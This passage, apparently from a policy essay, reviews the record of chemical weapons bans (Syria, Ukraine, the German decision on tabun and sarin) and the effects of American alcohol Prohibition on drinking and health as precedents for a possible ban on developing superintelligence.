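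Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, made its own sarin. It released the gas in a residential district of Matsumoto and, nine months later, on the Tokyo underground, where thousands of people needed medical help. This private group broke the ban, but it killed far fewer people than Iraq had at Halabja.

American intelligence estimated that more than 1,000 people died in Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, while Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, gives a figure of roughly 1,400. Syria joined the convention the month after the attack but used sarin again in 2017. It also dropped chlorine on rebel areas. Chlorine has many lawful industrial uses, but the convention bans its use as a weapon.

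By 2018, Assad's government had carried out an estimated 50 or more chemical attacks. OPCW investigators have formally identified the perpetrators in only seven cases across the whole war, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The gap is partly because it is hard to prove who carried out an attack in a war zone.

Assassins have used nerve agents on individuals. In 2017 two women smeared VX on the face of Kim Jong Nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. In 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter survived a Novichok attack in Salisbury, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died after contact with the discarded poison. The Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived poisoning with a similar agent in 2020. He died in a Russian prison in 2024. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st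 Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government thinks it "highly likely" that the cause was epibatidine, a toxin found in some frogs that is not in the same chemical family as sarin, VX and the Novichoks.

### Counting first uses from 1900 to 2019

Estimates of how common chemical warfare is depend on what counts as a case. Damir Kovačević, Afrimadona and Martin Claar reported 222 uses of chemical weapons in wars between states from 1900 to 2000. Critics who checked the underlying data found that the 222 cases were pairs of countries at war, not attacks, and that in most of them neither side had violated the rules. The data also ended in 1990.

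Only 29 of the pairs met the study's threshold for a violation. The critics removed six of these, mostly because the violation involved biological weapons or expanding bullets. The remaining 23 pairs came from four conflicts: the First World War, Italy's war in Ethiopia, Japan's war in China and the war between Iran and Iraq. The First World War supplied 18 of them, because each member of an alliance forms a separate pair with each of its enemies. The only two from after 1945 were Iraq's use of gas against Iran in 1983 and Iran's use of gas against Iraq in 1987, and the evidence against Iran is much thinner.

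The critics made their own list for 1900 to 2019. They counted each user once per conflict, at its first verified and intentional use, so an army that attacked several allied countries appeared only once. They included states, rebels and other political groups, but left out attacks that nobody could attribute, attacks by lone individuals, and primitive weapons such as poisoned arrows. They separated wars between states from civil wars and insurgencies, and classified other attacks case by case.

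Research has found that states rarely used chemical weapons against each other even before the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, while use within states has continued into this century. Most uses in the past 80 years involved attacks on civilians. If chemical warfare between states was already rare, the convention cannot be the only reason it has been rare since 1997.

This method counts the governments and groups that decided to use chemical weapons, but doesn't measure how much they used them. Syria's dozens of attacks in its civil war count as one first use, the same as a single attack by a small rebel group. It is also debatable which cases count as use between states. Cross includes Egypt's use of gas in Yemen and Libya's in 1987, although neither is among the four conflicts above. Adding them would still leave very few such cases since 1945.

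### Syria after Assad

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries destroyed the chemicals, and inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared. But they found so many gaps in the declaration that they never accepted it as complete.

Rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors look for chemical weapons he had hidden. Samples taken from one site in April 2025 contained signs of nerve agents, according to the United Nations' *Syria Chemical Weapons Concerns Widen with New Evidence*. Syria had declared 26 sites, but inspectors had information about more than 100 others. By May 2026 they had visited over 20 of these and found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination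 of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). UN News' *Syria* reported that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Syria's army is investigating how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

Russia, which had been Assad's ally, questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame. The new government has a motive to blame its predecessor, but inspectors found the munitions, and the discovery fits the doubts they had expressed since 2014.

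In June 2026 Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and more munitions to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In July it regained the voting rights that other members had taken away in 2021. In August it destroyed 42 aerial bombs under OPCW supervision, the first verified destruction of Syrian chemical munitions since 2014. Defence24 notes that the bombs were empty, so destroying them eliminated no nerve agent. Nineteen of the 26 problems that inspectors had identified in Syria's original declaration remained, and these may involve large quantities of chemical agents. In Damascus in October, OPCW head Sabrina Dallafior said the most urgent task was to assess the sites that posed the greatest risk of weapons spreading, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining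 Assad-era chemical weapons*.

Inspectors therefore knew for a decade that Syria was probably cheating but could not find the weapons until its government fell. In Libya, too, a new government revealed undeclared mustard gas after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Two of the eight countries that admitted to having chemical weapons are thus known to have hidden some, and other governments that have not fallen may be hiding weapons too.

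### Tear gas and choking agents in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has brought chemical weapons back into fighting between states. The published findings concern tear gas and a choking agent, both much less deadly than nerve agents.

CS is a tear gas that police use to control riots. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows this but forbids armies to use CS as a method of warfare. One reason is that soldiers under attack cannot immediately tell which gas is being used and may respond with a deadlier one. Ukraine says Russian troops use CS to force its soldiers out of trenches and buildings and into the open, where they are easier to attack.

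OPCW laboratories have repeatedly confirmed the riot control agent CS in samples from the Ukrainian front. The OPCW (2024) reported it in a grenade and in soil from a trench, and the OPCW (2025) announced a second finding three months later. A third report, in June 2025, covered three more incidents without identifying who was responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*. Chemistry World's *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine* attributed the first case to Russia, although the laboratories had only identified the chemical.

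On 17 November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation, conducted with OPCW help, that for the first time tied one of these attacks to the Russian military. It relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that appears to show a drone dropping a CS grenade on Ukrainian troops in September 2024 (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). Russia's envoy said the Telegram post was fabricated, while the OPCW said Ukraine's handling of the evidence met its standards (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Careful handling makes the laboratory results more reliable, but it is weaker evidence that the video is genuine.

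The choking agent is chloropicrin, which can kill in high concentrations in enclosed spaces. Dutch and German intelligence agencies say Russia uses it, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025). The United States made the same accusation earlier. The Star's *Russian use of chemical weapons against Ukraine 'widespread', Dutch defence minister says* (2025) noted that Reuters could not verify the use of banned chemicals by either side. The evidence for chloropicrin is therefore weaker than that for CS, which independent laboratories have confirmed.

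Ukraine counts 14,189 cases of Russia using munitions with hazardous chemicals since February 2023, and says 3,664 soldiers sought medical help, according to UA.News' *Rosja użyła broni chemicznej na froncie ponad 14 tysięcy razy* (2026). It had reported three deaths from exposure by early 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations* (2025). These figures come from one side in the war, and nobody has independently checked most of the cases. The death toll excludes soldiers whom Russian troops shot after the gas drove them into the open.

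### Judging the record by the four tests

Compliance with the ban on using nerve agents in war is high. Many states could have made them since 1936, but only Iraq and Syria, and possibly Egypt, have used them on a battlefield or against a civilian population. Compliance with the ban on stockpiles is harder to judge, because Syria and Libya both hid weapons from inspectors. Compliance with the ban on tear gas in war is very poor in Ukraine, if Ukraine's count of its use is even roughly right. The same convention covers all three, so a single figure for compliance would hide these differences.

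The ban on nerve gas has done a great deal of good even though compliance has been imperfect. Assad cheated and killed many Syrians, but the United States and Russia still destroyed their stockpiles.

The early bans did not delay nerve agents, because they left governments free to develop them. The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force only about 60 years after the discovery of tabun, the first nerve agent. It may have held back new agents since then, but this is hard to confirm because a secret programme would not publish its results. Its effect on existing arsenals is much clearer, since no member state now admits to having a stockpile.

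By the higher estimates, the attacks in the table killed about 6,500 people, plus an unknown number of Iranian soldiers. Gas killed 90,000 people in the First World War alone. Nobody can calculate from these figures how many lives the bans saved, because nobody knows how often armies would have used nerve gas without them, and armies that give up gas can kill people with explosives instead. Destroying the weapons was expensive, and Germany alone contributed more than €350 million, much of it for stocks in Russia. But the chemical industry kept its legitimate business, so people lost few benefits. The ban has very probably prevented more harm than it caused.

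The bans have also become more durable. The Hague declaration failed after 16 years, in the first war between the great powers that had signed it. Italy violated the Geneva Protocol after ten years, but it survived and is now more than a century old. The convention had been in force for about 20 years before a member carried out a documented nerve gas attack, and no member has withdrawn.

Countries that violate the convention but stay in it have faced only modest penalties. Syria lost its vote for five years. In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using riot-control gas in Ukraine, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Russia remains a member of the convention, but the same week it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat on the OPCW's governing council, with 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's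 111, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*.

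## Why armies have mostly left nerve gas unused

Very few of the states that could have used nerve gas have done so, but the ban may not be the reason. The precedent supports a ban on AI only if the prohibition itself restrained some of them, and scholars disagree about whether it did. They have offered four main explanations for why nerve gas has rarely been used: a taboo, fear of retaliation, low military value, and armies' dislike of gas.

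### The taboo

A weapons taboo is a shared belief that using a certain weapon is illegitimate, whatever its military value. In *Norms and Deterrence* (1996), the political scientists Price and Tannenwald argue that armies would have used more gas without such a taboo, though they do not claim that it was the only cause of their restraint.

They think the taboo owed a good deal to luck. Nobody had developed gas shells by 1899, when delegates at The Hague agreed to ban them, largely because they thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, British and American chemical companies exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs, and the two countries' army gas departments did the same to survive. This backfired, because a frightened public wanted gas banned. At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon,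 but the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through an absolute ban on its first use. The Washington treaty never took effect, but diplomats based the Geneva Protocol on its clause on gas.

According to Price and Tannenwald, the taboo on chemical weapons succeeded mainly because states adopted a rule against them before anyone had developed modern ones. If they are right, that is encouraging for precautionary bans. But the rule did not prevent the gas attacks of 1915 to 1918, so if it worked, it did so only after armies had ignored it in one war.

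### Retaliation, military value and military culture

Deterrence is the usual alternative to the taboo as an explanation. On this view, armies don't use gas because they expect gas in return, and the treaties add little.

Price and Tannenwald reply that armies often held back when they had no such retaliation to fear. Their examples include the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, and the Vietnam War. They also ask why governments should have feared retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, which both sides dropped on cities in the Second World War. In the First World War, both sides had gas from September 1915, and each went on using it for three years although the other always retaliated, so fear of retaliation can't be enough by itself to stop an army.

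The military historian Bret Devereaux (2020), in *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?*, thinks the arguments about morality and deterrence both wrongly assume that gas works well. The best modern armies survive by spreading out, hiding and moving quickly. Gas does little to help them, since it can contaminate ground they want to cross. Soldiers are also much easier to protect from gas than from explosives. A modern American gas mask with filters costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, together less than a rifle, while no suit can stop a one-ton bomb. Against a badly equipped enemy, a modern army can win without gas, as the American-led coalition did in the 1991 Gulf War, when it lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost more than 25,000.

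Devereaux's best evidence is that the United States and Russia destroyed their declared stocks of gas but kept their nuclear weapons and refused to join the treaties against land mines and cluster munitions. He concludes that they kept the weapons they expected to need.

The fourth explanation is the habits and beliefs of particular armies. Legro (1994) argues in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* that armed forces develop settled ideas about how to win wars and resist weapons that do not fit them. German officers wanted fast, decisive manoeuvres, and gas had slowed them down in the First World War. Many British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with gas and the way it complicated the battlefield. The Royal Air Force was more open to using gas, but not if that meant spending less on ordinary bombs.

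Jeffrey Legro compares gas with two other kinds of warfare that people condemned between the wars, submarine attacks on merchant ships and the bombing of civilians. Britain and Germany began the Second World War wanting limits on all three, but only the limit on gas lasted. The German navy had trained to attack trade and the Royal Air Force had built itself around bombing, whereas neither country had a powerful service that wanted to fight with gas. Fear of retaliation alone doesn't easily explain this, since each side could retaliate with bombs too. However, Price and Tannenwald could answer that officers disliked gas partly because of the taboo.

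### The German decision on tabun and sarin

Germany is the most important test, because it had nerve agents when its enemies did not. It stockpiled more than 12,000 tons of tabun, according to *Tabun (nerve agent)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, and began building a sarin factory during the war. Officers urged Hitler to use sarin. German attacks with the two agents might have changed the outcome of the war, according to an American army textbook on the medical effects of chemical weapons cited in Hot Air's *Riddle of why Hitler didn't use sarin gas remains unsolved* (2017).

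The best-known account of the decision comes from the memoirs of Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister. In May 1943, after the German defeat at Stalingrad, Hitler asked Speer and Otto Ambros, a chemist at IG Farben, about using gas. HistoryNet recounts that Ambros first warned Hitler against mustard gas, because the Allies could produce much more of it. Hitler was more interested in tabun, but Ambros said he doubted that only Germany had it. Chemists had described it as early as 1902, IG Farben had patented it in 1937, and since 1939 Allied scientific journals had published nothing on the relevant chemistry, which looked like wartime secrecy.

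Ambros was wrong, and the Allies knew nothing of tabun or sarin. Frank Dinan, a chemist at Canisius College in New York State, has claimed that Ambros exaggerated what the Allies could do and may have saved a great many lives by doing so, according to History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas*. But Ambros's reasoning was plausible, so he may have made an honest mistake, which would have had the same effect on Hitler.

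Courts at Nuremberg convicted both main witnesses to this story, Speer and Ambros, and each had reason to present himself as someone who had restrained Hitler. Ambros, testifying as a defendant, dated the meeting to 15 May 1943, according to the transcript in Mazal Library's *Nuernberg Military Tribunal, Volume VII*. On the next page of the transcript, on the website PHDN, he said that those present also discussed an army high command proposal to expand tabun production, which the army withdrew a few months later. He added that Speer called him in again in August 1944 because some people still wanted to use gas. If so, the May 1943 meeting did not settle the matter.

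The German military's own papers are better evidence, because officers wrote them at the time and not in their own defence. Legro found several cases in which German commanders played down a possible reason to start a gas war:

- In September 1939, Polish troops used mustard gas to defend a bridge at Jasło and killed several Germans. The army assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Franz Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
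- In the summer of 1941, German units sent in five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but commanders conceded only that the Soviets might have dropped a single gas bomb.
- In February 1945, the high command ordered gas supplies to be moved away from the advancing Allies, because destroying them might give the enemy a pretext.
- That April, after an accident at a depot contaminated the land for 20 kilometres around, the military proposed telling the Allies where its remaining gas was. Hitler refused.

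These papers do not record why Hitler decided against using nerve agents. But commanders who worry about giving the enemy a pretext for gas warfare clearly expect to suffer from it. The papers therefore support the retaliation explanation at least as much as Legro's, especially for 1945, when Germany could no longer protect its cities from Allied bombers.

Germany also had practical reasons not to use gas. Legro (2000) points out in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that when the war began, Germany did not have many of its newest agents in a form it could fire or drop. Its early victories made gas seem unnecessary, and raw materials later ran short. There is little or no solid evidence for the popular theory that Hitler hated gas because he had been gassed in 1918, according to *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It*.

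Fear of retaliation seems the best explanation for the later years of the war, even though the Allied nerve agents that Ambros warned of did not exist. Military culture and quick success explain the early years well. The taboo is least convincing as an explanation of Hitler's own motives, since his regime was murdering Jews with gas throughout this period. It may still have mattered indirectly if international disapproval discouraged the German army from preparing for gas warfare in the 1930s.

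### How near the Allies came to using gas

The Allies expected to use gas if Germany did. Marion Girard Dorsey's book *Holding Their Breath* describes chemical weapons as a constant background consideration in Western strategy, according to a 2024 review in EuropeNow. In 1942 Churchill promised Stalin that Britain would gas Germany if Germany gassed the Soviet Union. His military chiefs were alarmed, partly because they would have had to take the Soviet Union's word that an attack had happened.

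The Allies also moved gas close to the fighting in case they needed it. In December 1943 German bombers hit the *John Harvey*, an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs, in the Italian harbour of Bari. The gas spread through the water and over the town, and by Legro's account about 1,000 civilians, as well as soldiers, died in the disaster. The Allies tried to keep the cause secret. When that failed, they prepared a statement that they would use gas only if the enemy did so first. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell set off an Allied gas store, and the cloud drifted towards German lines. The Allied commander told his German opponent that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

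Britain came closest to using gas first in July 1944, when German flying bombs were hitting London and Churchill asked his military staff to consider gassing German cities. The chiefs of staff opposed the idea because they did not want to replace high explosives and incendiaries, which they considered proven, with gas. Their objection was about military value, not legality, though Legro thinks the air force's faith in ordinary bombing biased their judgement.

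The war against Japan gives better evidence for a taboo. Price and Tannenwald argue that gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands, and that the United States did not use it although Japan posed no threat of retaliation. They slightly overstate the last point, since Japan had gas, and in 1942 British commanders feared that Japan might use it in India. But by 1945 Japan could have done little to the United States in return. American troops burned men alive in the caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered it illegitimate to gas them. Cruelty cannot explain the difference, and it is difficult to explain by military value.

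### What the users of gas had in common

The states that used gas on a large scale after 1918 generally attacked people who had little protection against it and none to use in return. This was true of the Ethiopians, and largely true of the Chinese troops whom Japan attacked, the Iranians in the early years of their war with Iraq, and the Kurds and Syrians whose own governments gassed them. Each explanation for why armies rarely use gas can be tested against these cases.

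| Explanation | Prediction about targets without masks or the means to retaliate | Fit with the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Taboo | Most armies spare them as well, and those that do not will hide it or claim an exception | Explains the denials and many unused opportunities, but not why the victims were so vulnerable |
| Fear of retaliation | Armies gas them whenever it would help | Fits the victims well, but armies also spared many enemies who could not retaliate |
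| Low military value | Weak armies gas them, while strong ones win by other means | Fits Iraq and Syria best |
| Military culture | It depends on the attacking army more than on the target | Hard to judge, since Legro's study of gas covers only Britain and Germany |

The record best fits the prediction that armies use gas on people who cannot protect themselves or retaliate. We cannot tell whether masks or the threat of retaliation did more to deter attacks, because the victims usually had neither. Vulnerability alone did not make an attack likely, since armies have fought many defenceless enemies since 1918 and gassed only some of them.

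Devereaux's explanation fits many of the cases in which armies held back. It also fits Iraq, which turned to gas when its attempts at mobile warfare failed and it had to stop massed Iranian infantry, some without rifles. Assad's army was short of soldiers and modern bombs, and it besieged cities for years at a time. Its alternative to gas was often a barrel packed with explosives and scrap metal. Italy fits less well, because it used gas despite having aircraft, tanks and far better weapons than Ethiopia. Devereaux could say that Italy did not fight in the modern way in 1935, but his explanation becomes hard to test if any army that uses gas counts as backward.

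The taboo accounts for how those who used gas behaved afterwards. Iraq did not admit to using it until the last year of its war with Iran, and even then said it supported the general rule against gas. Both sides in Syria denied using it. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) takes this as a sign that governments could not admit to using gas and still expect to be accepted. Denial is fairly weak evidence of restraint, though, because many governments deny torture while practising it.

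Price and Tannenwald add that the taboo has protected some people more than others. The 1899 declaration applied only between the states that signed it, and European governments treated membership as a mark of civilisation. Italy justified its conduct by calling Ethiopia unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told his critics that they lived on "a civilized continent". This helps to explain why Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1936 but not Europeans a few years later. But the Ethiopians also couldn't retaliate, so the case fits the deterrence explanation just as well.

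Fear of punishment by other countries cannot have restrained many governments, because punishment has been unreliable. Price (2013) observes in *The World's Red Line* that the United States threatened force after the 2013 attack on Ghouta, but had not done so over more than 100,000 earlier casualties in Syria. By contrast, when Sudan was accused of using chemical weapons, the OPCW did not investigate and even admitted Sudan to its executive council, according to War on the Rocks.

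### Whether gas was useless

The claim that gas is useless rests largely on the First World War, in which gas killed 90,000 of the roughly nine million soldiers who died, or about 1 per cent. According to a Cato Institute article, wounds from conventional weapons were 10 to 12 times as likely to be fatal as gas injuries. Some military writers, such as Basil Liddell Hart, came to see gas as comparatively humane because it put soldiers out of action without killing many of them. The official British history of the war concluded in a footnote that gas had "made war uncomfortable" to no purpose.

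The Cato ratio cannot be right for the war as a whole. If 90,000 of about a million gas casualties died, the death rate was 9 per cent, and ten times that rate would mean that conventional weapons killed nine in ten of the soldiers they hit. The ratio probably describes well-equipped armies on the western front. By the usual estimate, more than half of gas deaths were Russian, and Russia's army was slow to get good masks. The low average death rate therefore reflects the protection masks gave as much as the lethality of the gas itself.

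These figures are an even worse guide to nerve agents, which no army had yet. Devereaux estimates that sarin is about 30 times as lethal as mustard gas. Chlorine and phosgene attack the lungs, so a good mask stops them. Mustard gas burns the skin but seldom kills that way. Nerve agents can kill through the skin as well as the lungs, and a small drop of VX is enough. A soldier therefore needs to be wearing a full suit before the attack. Allied troops in 1944 had masks but did not know that nerve agents existed, and their doctors had not trained to treat the victims.

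Suits have since reduced this advantage, and Devereaux is probably right that a modern army would lose fewer soldiers to sarin than to an equal effort with explosives. But an army can gain from gas without killing anyone. Soldiers in masks and suits overheat, see badly and tire quickly, so forcing them to dress for gas makes them fight worse. Gas can also terrify people into leaving. Engelsberg Ideas' *Chemical weapons and war* claims that the 2013 attack near Damascus stopped the rebels when Assad was close to defeat, although the war went on for another 11 years. Cross also rejects the idea that such weapons have no place in modern conflicts, citing their use against insurgents in wars like Rhodesia's.

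Military planners have generally seen some use for gas. British officers who tested a method of spraying gas in December 1939 said it could be of great value. Price and Tannenwald list Dunkirk and the Normandy landings among the occasions when planners recognised that gas could have been extremely useful, since both crowded many soldiers onto beaches. Gas has been useful in some situations and against some enemies, a much weaker claim than Devereaux's comparison with the bomber airship.

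### Whether the taboo made gas less useful

Price and Tannenwald also reply that a weapon's usefulness depends partly on how much an army invests in it, and that the taboo discouraged investment. Officers who expect politicians to forbid a weapon have little reason to train with it, design equipment for it or build a career on it. It then performs badly in tests and plans, and people conclude that it was never any good. Historians generally agree that poor preparation was one reason armies did not use gas in the Second World War. Price and Tannenwald attribute much of that poor preparation to moral and legal opposition.

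Gas improved quickly during the First World War, when armies did invest in it. Germany was using phosgene within eight months of its chlorine attack at Ypres. Weekly, an American army colonel, reports an estimate that phosgene was 18 times as powerful as chlorine. Mustard gas followed in July 1917. If armies had kept working at that pace through the 1920s and 1930s, they might have entered the Second World War with much better gas and the habit of using it.

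This argument works better for the years between the world wars than for the Cold War. The taboo plainly didn't stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building huge arsenals of gas, though Devereaux thinks they never found a good way to use them against each other. The taboo might have limited how far officers included gas in their ordinary plans, but both countries also had nuclear weapons, which made gas less important regardless of the taboo.

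The evidence does not show exactly how much each cause contributed, and Price and Tannenwald reject giving each explanation a percentage because the causes affected one another. The prohibition probably restrained some armies, mainly by keeping gas out of their routine plans and making its first use a serious political decision, but most of them could manage without gas.

### A technology that armies want

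Devereaux thinks that efforts to ban effective weapons will probably never succeed, and that gas would return if someone invented an agent that could defeat protective suits. Legro's comparison supports this pessimism, since the limits on submarines and bombing collapsed early in the war. A ban on any other technology that armies badly want would probably fail too.

But if Price and Tannenwald are right, an early ban can keep demand for such a technology from growing, because fewer officers and companies come to depend on it.

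Fear of retaliation can stop an army from using even a weapon it values, as it probably did in Germany. This deterrent worked because each side kept gas ready to fire back, which the Geneva Protocol allowed. A ban on developing superintelligence could not rely on retaliation in kind, because a government that prepared its own superintelligence to retaliate with would be breaking the ban. Governments would have to threaten something else, such as sanctions or an attack on the violator's data centres, and carry out the threat before the system was finished.

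## What alcohol Prohibition did to drinking, health and crime

Historians and economists who have studied American Prohibition mostly agree that drinking fell, though many people believe that Prohibition, unlike the ban on nerve gas, changed nothing or made things worse. Researchers disagree about how far drinking fell, how much of the fall the ban caused, and whether the ban led to more murders.

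### What the law forbade and allowed

The Eighteenth Amendment took effect on 17 January 1920. It banned making, selling, transporting, importing and exporting "intoxicating liquors" for drinking, but not drinking them. In the Volstead Act, Congress defined "intoxicating" to cover almost every alcoholic drink, even weak beer. This stunned the brewers, who had expected moderate-strength beer to stay legal, as the historian Jack Blocker recounts in *Did Prohibition Really Work?* (2006). It also shocked voters who had wanted to control other people's drinking but saw nothing wrong with their own.

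The Act had several exemptions. People could keep alcohol at home and serve it to their families and guests, which favoured anyone rich enough to have filled a cellar before the ban. Doctors could prescribe up to a pint of spirits per patient every ten days. Clergy could obtain wine for religious services, and factories could keep using industrial alcohol.

Householders could also make cider and fruit juice if they were not intoxicating. The Act's strict definition of liquor did not apply to these drinks, so a prosecutor had to prove that they could make someone drunk. Grape growers profited from the ban by selling concentrate, which customers could dilute and leave to ferment.

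Prohibition destroyed most of the legal alcohol industry. The United States had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later. The number of wineries fell from 318 in 1914 to 27 in 1925, and the number of legal retailers fell by 90 per cent.

### Estimating how much people drank

Alcohol tax records give a fair idea of how much people drank before 1920, but they don't cover bootleggers' sales during Prohibition. Economists therefore estimate drinking in those years from proxies, which are measures that officials kept recording and that tend to rise and fall with drinking.

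*Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) estimates drinking from deaths from cirrhosis of the liver, deaths from alcoholism, admissions to mental hospitals for alcoholic psychosis, and arrests for drunkenness. It measures how closely each followed drinking in years with good records of consumption, then uses those relationships to estimate drinking in the years without them. By these estimates, drinking fell at first to about 30 per cent of its pre-Prohibition level, recovered to 60–70 per cent within several years, and hardly changed when Prohibition ended.

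Every proxy for drinking can mislead. Arrests for drunkenness could fall because police wanted to show that Prohibition was working, or rise because they took the new law seriously. Cirrhosis usually takes years of heavy drinking to develop, but the liver can partly recover when a drinker stops. Cirrhosis deaths may therefore fall soon after drinking falls and rise only slowly after it resumes, which would make the ban look more durable than it was. Deaths from alcoholism may instead overstate drinking, since bootleg liquor could be poisonous and kill people who had not drunk very much.

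*The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption* (Dills, Jacobson and Miron, 2005) looked more closely at arrests. Two campaign groups had surveyed police departments in the 1920s. One supported Prohibition and had figures for up to 301 cities, and the other opposed it and had figures for up to 599. The two sets mostly agree even though the groups had opposing aims, which makes the figures more credible. Before 1920, arrests had also followed recorded drinking closely, with a correlation of about 0.9 (1 would be perfect).

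Dills and colleagues compared each city with its own past, allowing for its existing trend, alcohol taxes, national income, the share of young people in the population, and any state ban. They estimated that Prohibition cut arrests by roughly 20–30 per cent in 1920–22 and had almost no effect in 1923–25.

Americans may still have been drinking less in 1925 than in 1915. From 1923, arrests were 36 to 52 per cent below their average before 1918, but Dills and colleagues attribute the gap to the other factors in their calculation. That conclusion depends heavily on what they assume would have happened without the ban. Arrests had fallen every year from 1913 to 1920, so extending each city's trend may produce a forecast of further decline, in which case the low arrests of later years are not counted as an effect of Prohibition. If the decline would have stopped without the ban, Prohibition had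 a larger effect than they estimate.

### Wartime limits and earlier state bans

Much of the disagreement comes down to which years people compare, because Prohibition did not begin all at once. Thirty-two states had passed their own bans by 1920, and the federal government had added restrictions during the First World War:

- In February 1917 Congress forbade shipping liquor into states that banned its manufacture and sale.
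- In August 1917 it stopped distillers from making spirits out of foodstuffs.
- In September 1918 it closed the breweries.
- From July 1919 it banned the sale of alcohol for drinking, except for export.

Anyone who compares 1925 with 1915 credits Prohibition with the effects of all these measures and of anything else that changed in those ten years. Comparing 1925 with 1919 instead leaves out the effects of the earlier measures.

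Many of the state bans were weak. Only 13 of the 32 dry states also barred people from bringing in alcohol from elsewhere. Alabama let each citizen import two quarts of spirits, two gallons of wine or five gallons of beer every 15 days. The dry states tended to be rural, and in 1918 more than half of Americans still lived in states without a ban.

Dills and Miron (2003) used death rates from each state to separate these influences in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*. Cirrhosis deaths averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people a year under national Prohibition, against 11.5 in the other years from 1900 to 1997. But the death rate had started falling in 1908 and had nearly reached its 1920 level by 1919. It fell most steeply in states without their own bans, such as New York and Pennsylvania, so the state bans are very unlikely to have been the main cause.

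Dills and Miron also doubt that the wartime measures had much effect, because Congress provided no money to enforce them. They suggest other reasons for the decline. Immigration collapsed during the war, which changed the make-up of the population, and the influenza epidemic of 1918 may have killed people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis.

They estimate that national Prohibition itself reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10–20 per cent. This is much less than the simple comparison suggests because, in their calculation, the death rate changes slowly. About 87 per cent of any change carries over into the following year, so a sudden fall is still about half as large five years later (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). They therefore attribute much of the low death rate of the 1920s to whatever reduced cirrhosis in 1917–19. The estimate is imprecise, with results ranging from a 31 per cent reduction to a 21 per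 cent increase depending on how they set up the calculation.

Someone who counts the wartime measures as part of Prohibition could reasonably reach a higher estimate of its effect, since closing the breweries in 1918 was a ban on making beer, regardless of what Congress called it. But those measures would not explain a decline that began in 1908.

Blocker compares drinking before Prohibition with drinking after repeal, when legal sales and tax records resumed. At the peak before the ban, Americans of drinking age drank an average of 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol a year. Just after repeal, they drank 1.2 gallons. Prohibition doesn't explain the whole drop, because the Depression had left people with little money, and the later figure probably misses some untaxed liquor. But consumption was still only about 2 gallons in the prosperous 1950s and did not pass the old peak until the early 1970s.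 Blocker thinks Prohibition taught many people to drink little or nothing. In 1939, 42 per cent of Americans told pollsters that they did not drink at all, although there is no poll from before the ban to compare this with.

| Measure | Years compared | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drinking, estimated from several proxies | Early Prohibition with the years before it | About 70% lower |
| Drinking, estimated from several proxies | Later Prohibition with the years before it | 30–40% lower |
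| Drunkenness arrests | 1923–25 with the average before 1918 | 36–52% lower |
| Drunkenness arrests, allowing for other causes | 1920–22 | 20–30% lower |
| Drunkenness arrests, allowing for other causes | 1923–25 | About zero |
| Cirrhosis deaths | 1920–33 with the rest of 1900–97 | 37% lower |
| Cirrhosis deaths, allowing for other causes | 1920–33 | 10–20% lower |
| Legal consumption | Just after repeal with the peak before the ban | 54% lower |

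Americans almost certainly drank less in the 1920s than before the First World War. Simple comparisons show declines of roughly a third or more, but estimates that allow for other causes are much smaller. Prohibition, which began in 1920, seems to have caused only part of the decline, and its effect faded as illegal suppliers established themselves. Canadian customs, for example, cleared 665,000 gallons of whisky for export to the United States in 1925 and 1.2 million in 1928.

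### Illness and death

The state bans may have done more good than Dills and Miron thought. In *Did Early Twentieth‐Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?*, Law and Marks (2020) studied the bans introduced between 1900 and 1920. They found that the bans significantly reduced deaths from alcohol-related diseases and from bad decisions that alcohol makes more likely, taken together.

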